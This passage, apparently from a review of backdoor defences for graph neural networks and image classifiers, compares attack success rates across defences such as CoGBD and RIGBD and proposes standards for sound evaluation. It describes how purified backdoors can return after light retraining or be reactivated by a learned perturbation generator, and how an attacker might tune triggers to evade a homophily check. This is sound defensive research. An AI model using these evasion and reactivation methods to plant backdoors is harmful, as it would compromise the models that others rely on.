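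The 3% limit is also too low to cover every poisoned node on Cora. The attacks use 160 nodes (40 victims, each with three trigger nodes), while 3% of the training graph is about 69. CoGBD still reduced all three subgraph attacks on Cora to an ASR of 0%, so its training step must counteract triggers that the search misses.

The table gives the ASR under SPEAR.

| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
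|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 92.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
| ABL | 97.1% | 93.1% | 20.0% | 95.1% |
| Prune | 99.6% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Outlier detection | 99.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 72.6% |
| RIGBD | 62.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CoGBD | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 20.0% attack success rate against ABL on Flickr is an average of five runs, so the attack may have succeeded completely in one run and failed in the other four.

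The paper presents a theorem that any effective attack lowers the average feature-based homophily of poisoned nodes, but the measured drop is sometimes small. On Flickr, SPEAR's victims averaged 0.31, compared with 0.32 for clean nodes. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's trigger nodes averaged 0.80, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes. The difference was much larger for SPEAR on OGB-arxiv, where victims averaged 0.09 and clean nodes 0.81. An attacker could try to close the gap by adding this measure to the trigger's training loss, just as UGBA added the similarity that Prune relies on.

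### Conflicting results for RIGBD

Both papers report weaknesses in RIGBD, but their results conflict on where it is weak. The table compares the ASRs they report for RIGBD with those in the original RIGBD paper, averaged over the same four datasets.

| Attack | RIGBD's original tests | CoGBD tests | PRAETORIAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.7% |
| UGBA | 0.0% | 6.2% | 47.0% |
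| DPGBA | 0.0% | 6.0% | 79.6% |

The PRAETORIAN experiments used a quarter as many victims on Cora and PubMed, which may have made RIGBD's search harder there. But all three papers used the same number of victims on Flickr (160) and OGB-arxiv (565). With GTA on OGB-arxiv, RIGBD's ASR was 94.64% in the PRAETORIAN experiments, compared with 0.01% in the RIGBD paper and 0.00% in the CoGBD paper. The cause could be the attack's settings or RIGBD's, and running RIGBD on one shared set of poisoned graphs would help distinguish them. The SPEAR result is easier to accept because its cause is clear.

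Both comparisons omit most of the unlearning methods for graphs. The PRAETORIAN comparison includes RIGBD but not ABL, and the CoGBD comparison includes both methods. Neither includes MADE, although it also works on node classification. Neither includes GCleaner or GraphNAD, but their own tests cover only graph classification.

### Whether a removed backdoor returns

A defence that withstands every trigger may still leave traces of the backdoor in the model's weights, as Zhu and colleagues found when they retrained purified image models. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) had already run a similar test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They purified backdoored models with five defences, including ANP and a trigger recovery method, then trained the models for five more epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images carried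 the trigger and the target label. They made up less than 1% of the original poisoned images, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with an injection rate of 5%.

The backdoor quickly returned after all five defences. On average, the ASR rose back to about 82% in models purified with ANP and about 85% in those purified with FST, a fine-tuning defence. Two controls kept a low ASR after the same training on a few poisoned images. One had never had a backdoor, so those images weren't enough to create one from scratch. The other was a backdoored model that Min and colleagues had fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels.

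They attribute the difference to how far each defence moves the weights. Unlearning the real trigger moved the model well away from the backdoored one, while the other defences left it close enough for a little retraining to restore the backdoor. Their own defence computes its updates at a point between the backdoored and purified weights, which pushes the purified model further away. Its ASR stayed low after retraining.

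An attacker can sometimes reactivate the backdoor without changing the purified model's weights. Min and colleagues did this by training a generator to add small changes to each image, so that the purified model's outputs matched those of the retrained version. The first generator also made clean models misclassify images, so they added a penalty to make the changes rely on the backdoor.

These findings raise particular doubt about GCleaner, because the recovered trigger it unlearns only partly resembles the attacker's. The main tests of GCleaner, GraphNAD and RIGBD measure ASR straight after the defence, so they do not show whether the backdoor would return.

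Repeating the experiment on graphs would require a larger share of the poisoned data, because the AIDS example has only 80 poisoned molecules and 1% of that is less than one. That larger share might be enough to give a clean GNN the backdoor too, so it would be more useful to compare how many poisoned molecules the purified GNN and a clean one each need to learn it. RIGBD trains its final model from random weights, so no earlier backdoor can return. But the model still learns a response to the trigger, and a few wrongly labelled examples might reverse that response.

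### What a sound test would contain

A sound test would include attacks whose triggers change edges, features or both, with correct labels on the poisoned examples in some attacks and false labels in others. At least one attack should be optimised against the complete defence, preferably by researchers who didn't design the defence. Publishing the poisoned graphs would let others check whether a surprising result comes from the attack or the defence.

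An evaluation should compare each attack success rate (ASR) with the undefended model's ASR, the chance level, and the ASR of the same triggers on a model trained without poison, which can be much higher than chance. The ASR should exclude test inputs that already belong to the target class.

Researchers should also report accuracy for each class, with and without the trigger. Accuracy without the trigger would reveal whether the network has stopped predicting the target class, as may have happened to GraphNAD on COLLAB. Accuracy with the trigger would show whether the network again classifies the attacked inputs correctly, and whether it now avoids the target label even for inputs that belong to that class.

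Papers should give the amount of clean data as a number of examples as well as a percentage, since 3% means 60 molecules in AIDS but 150 graphs in COLLAB. The number should include any examples used to choose settings. GCleaner and GraphNAD both take their clean graphs from the test set, so those graphs must be left out when measuring accuracy. GraphNAD's adaptive test on AIDS appears to have left them out, because its accuracies fit a test set of 340 molecules, the original 400 minus the 60 used for the defence.
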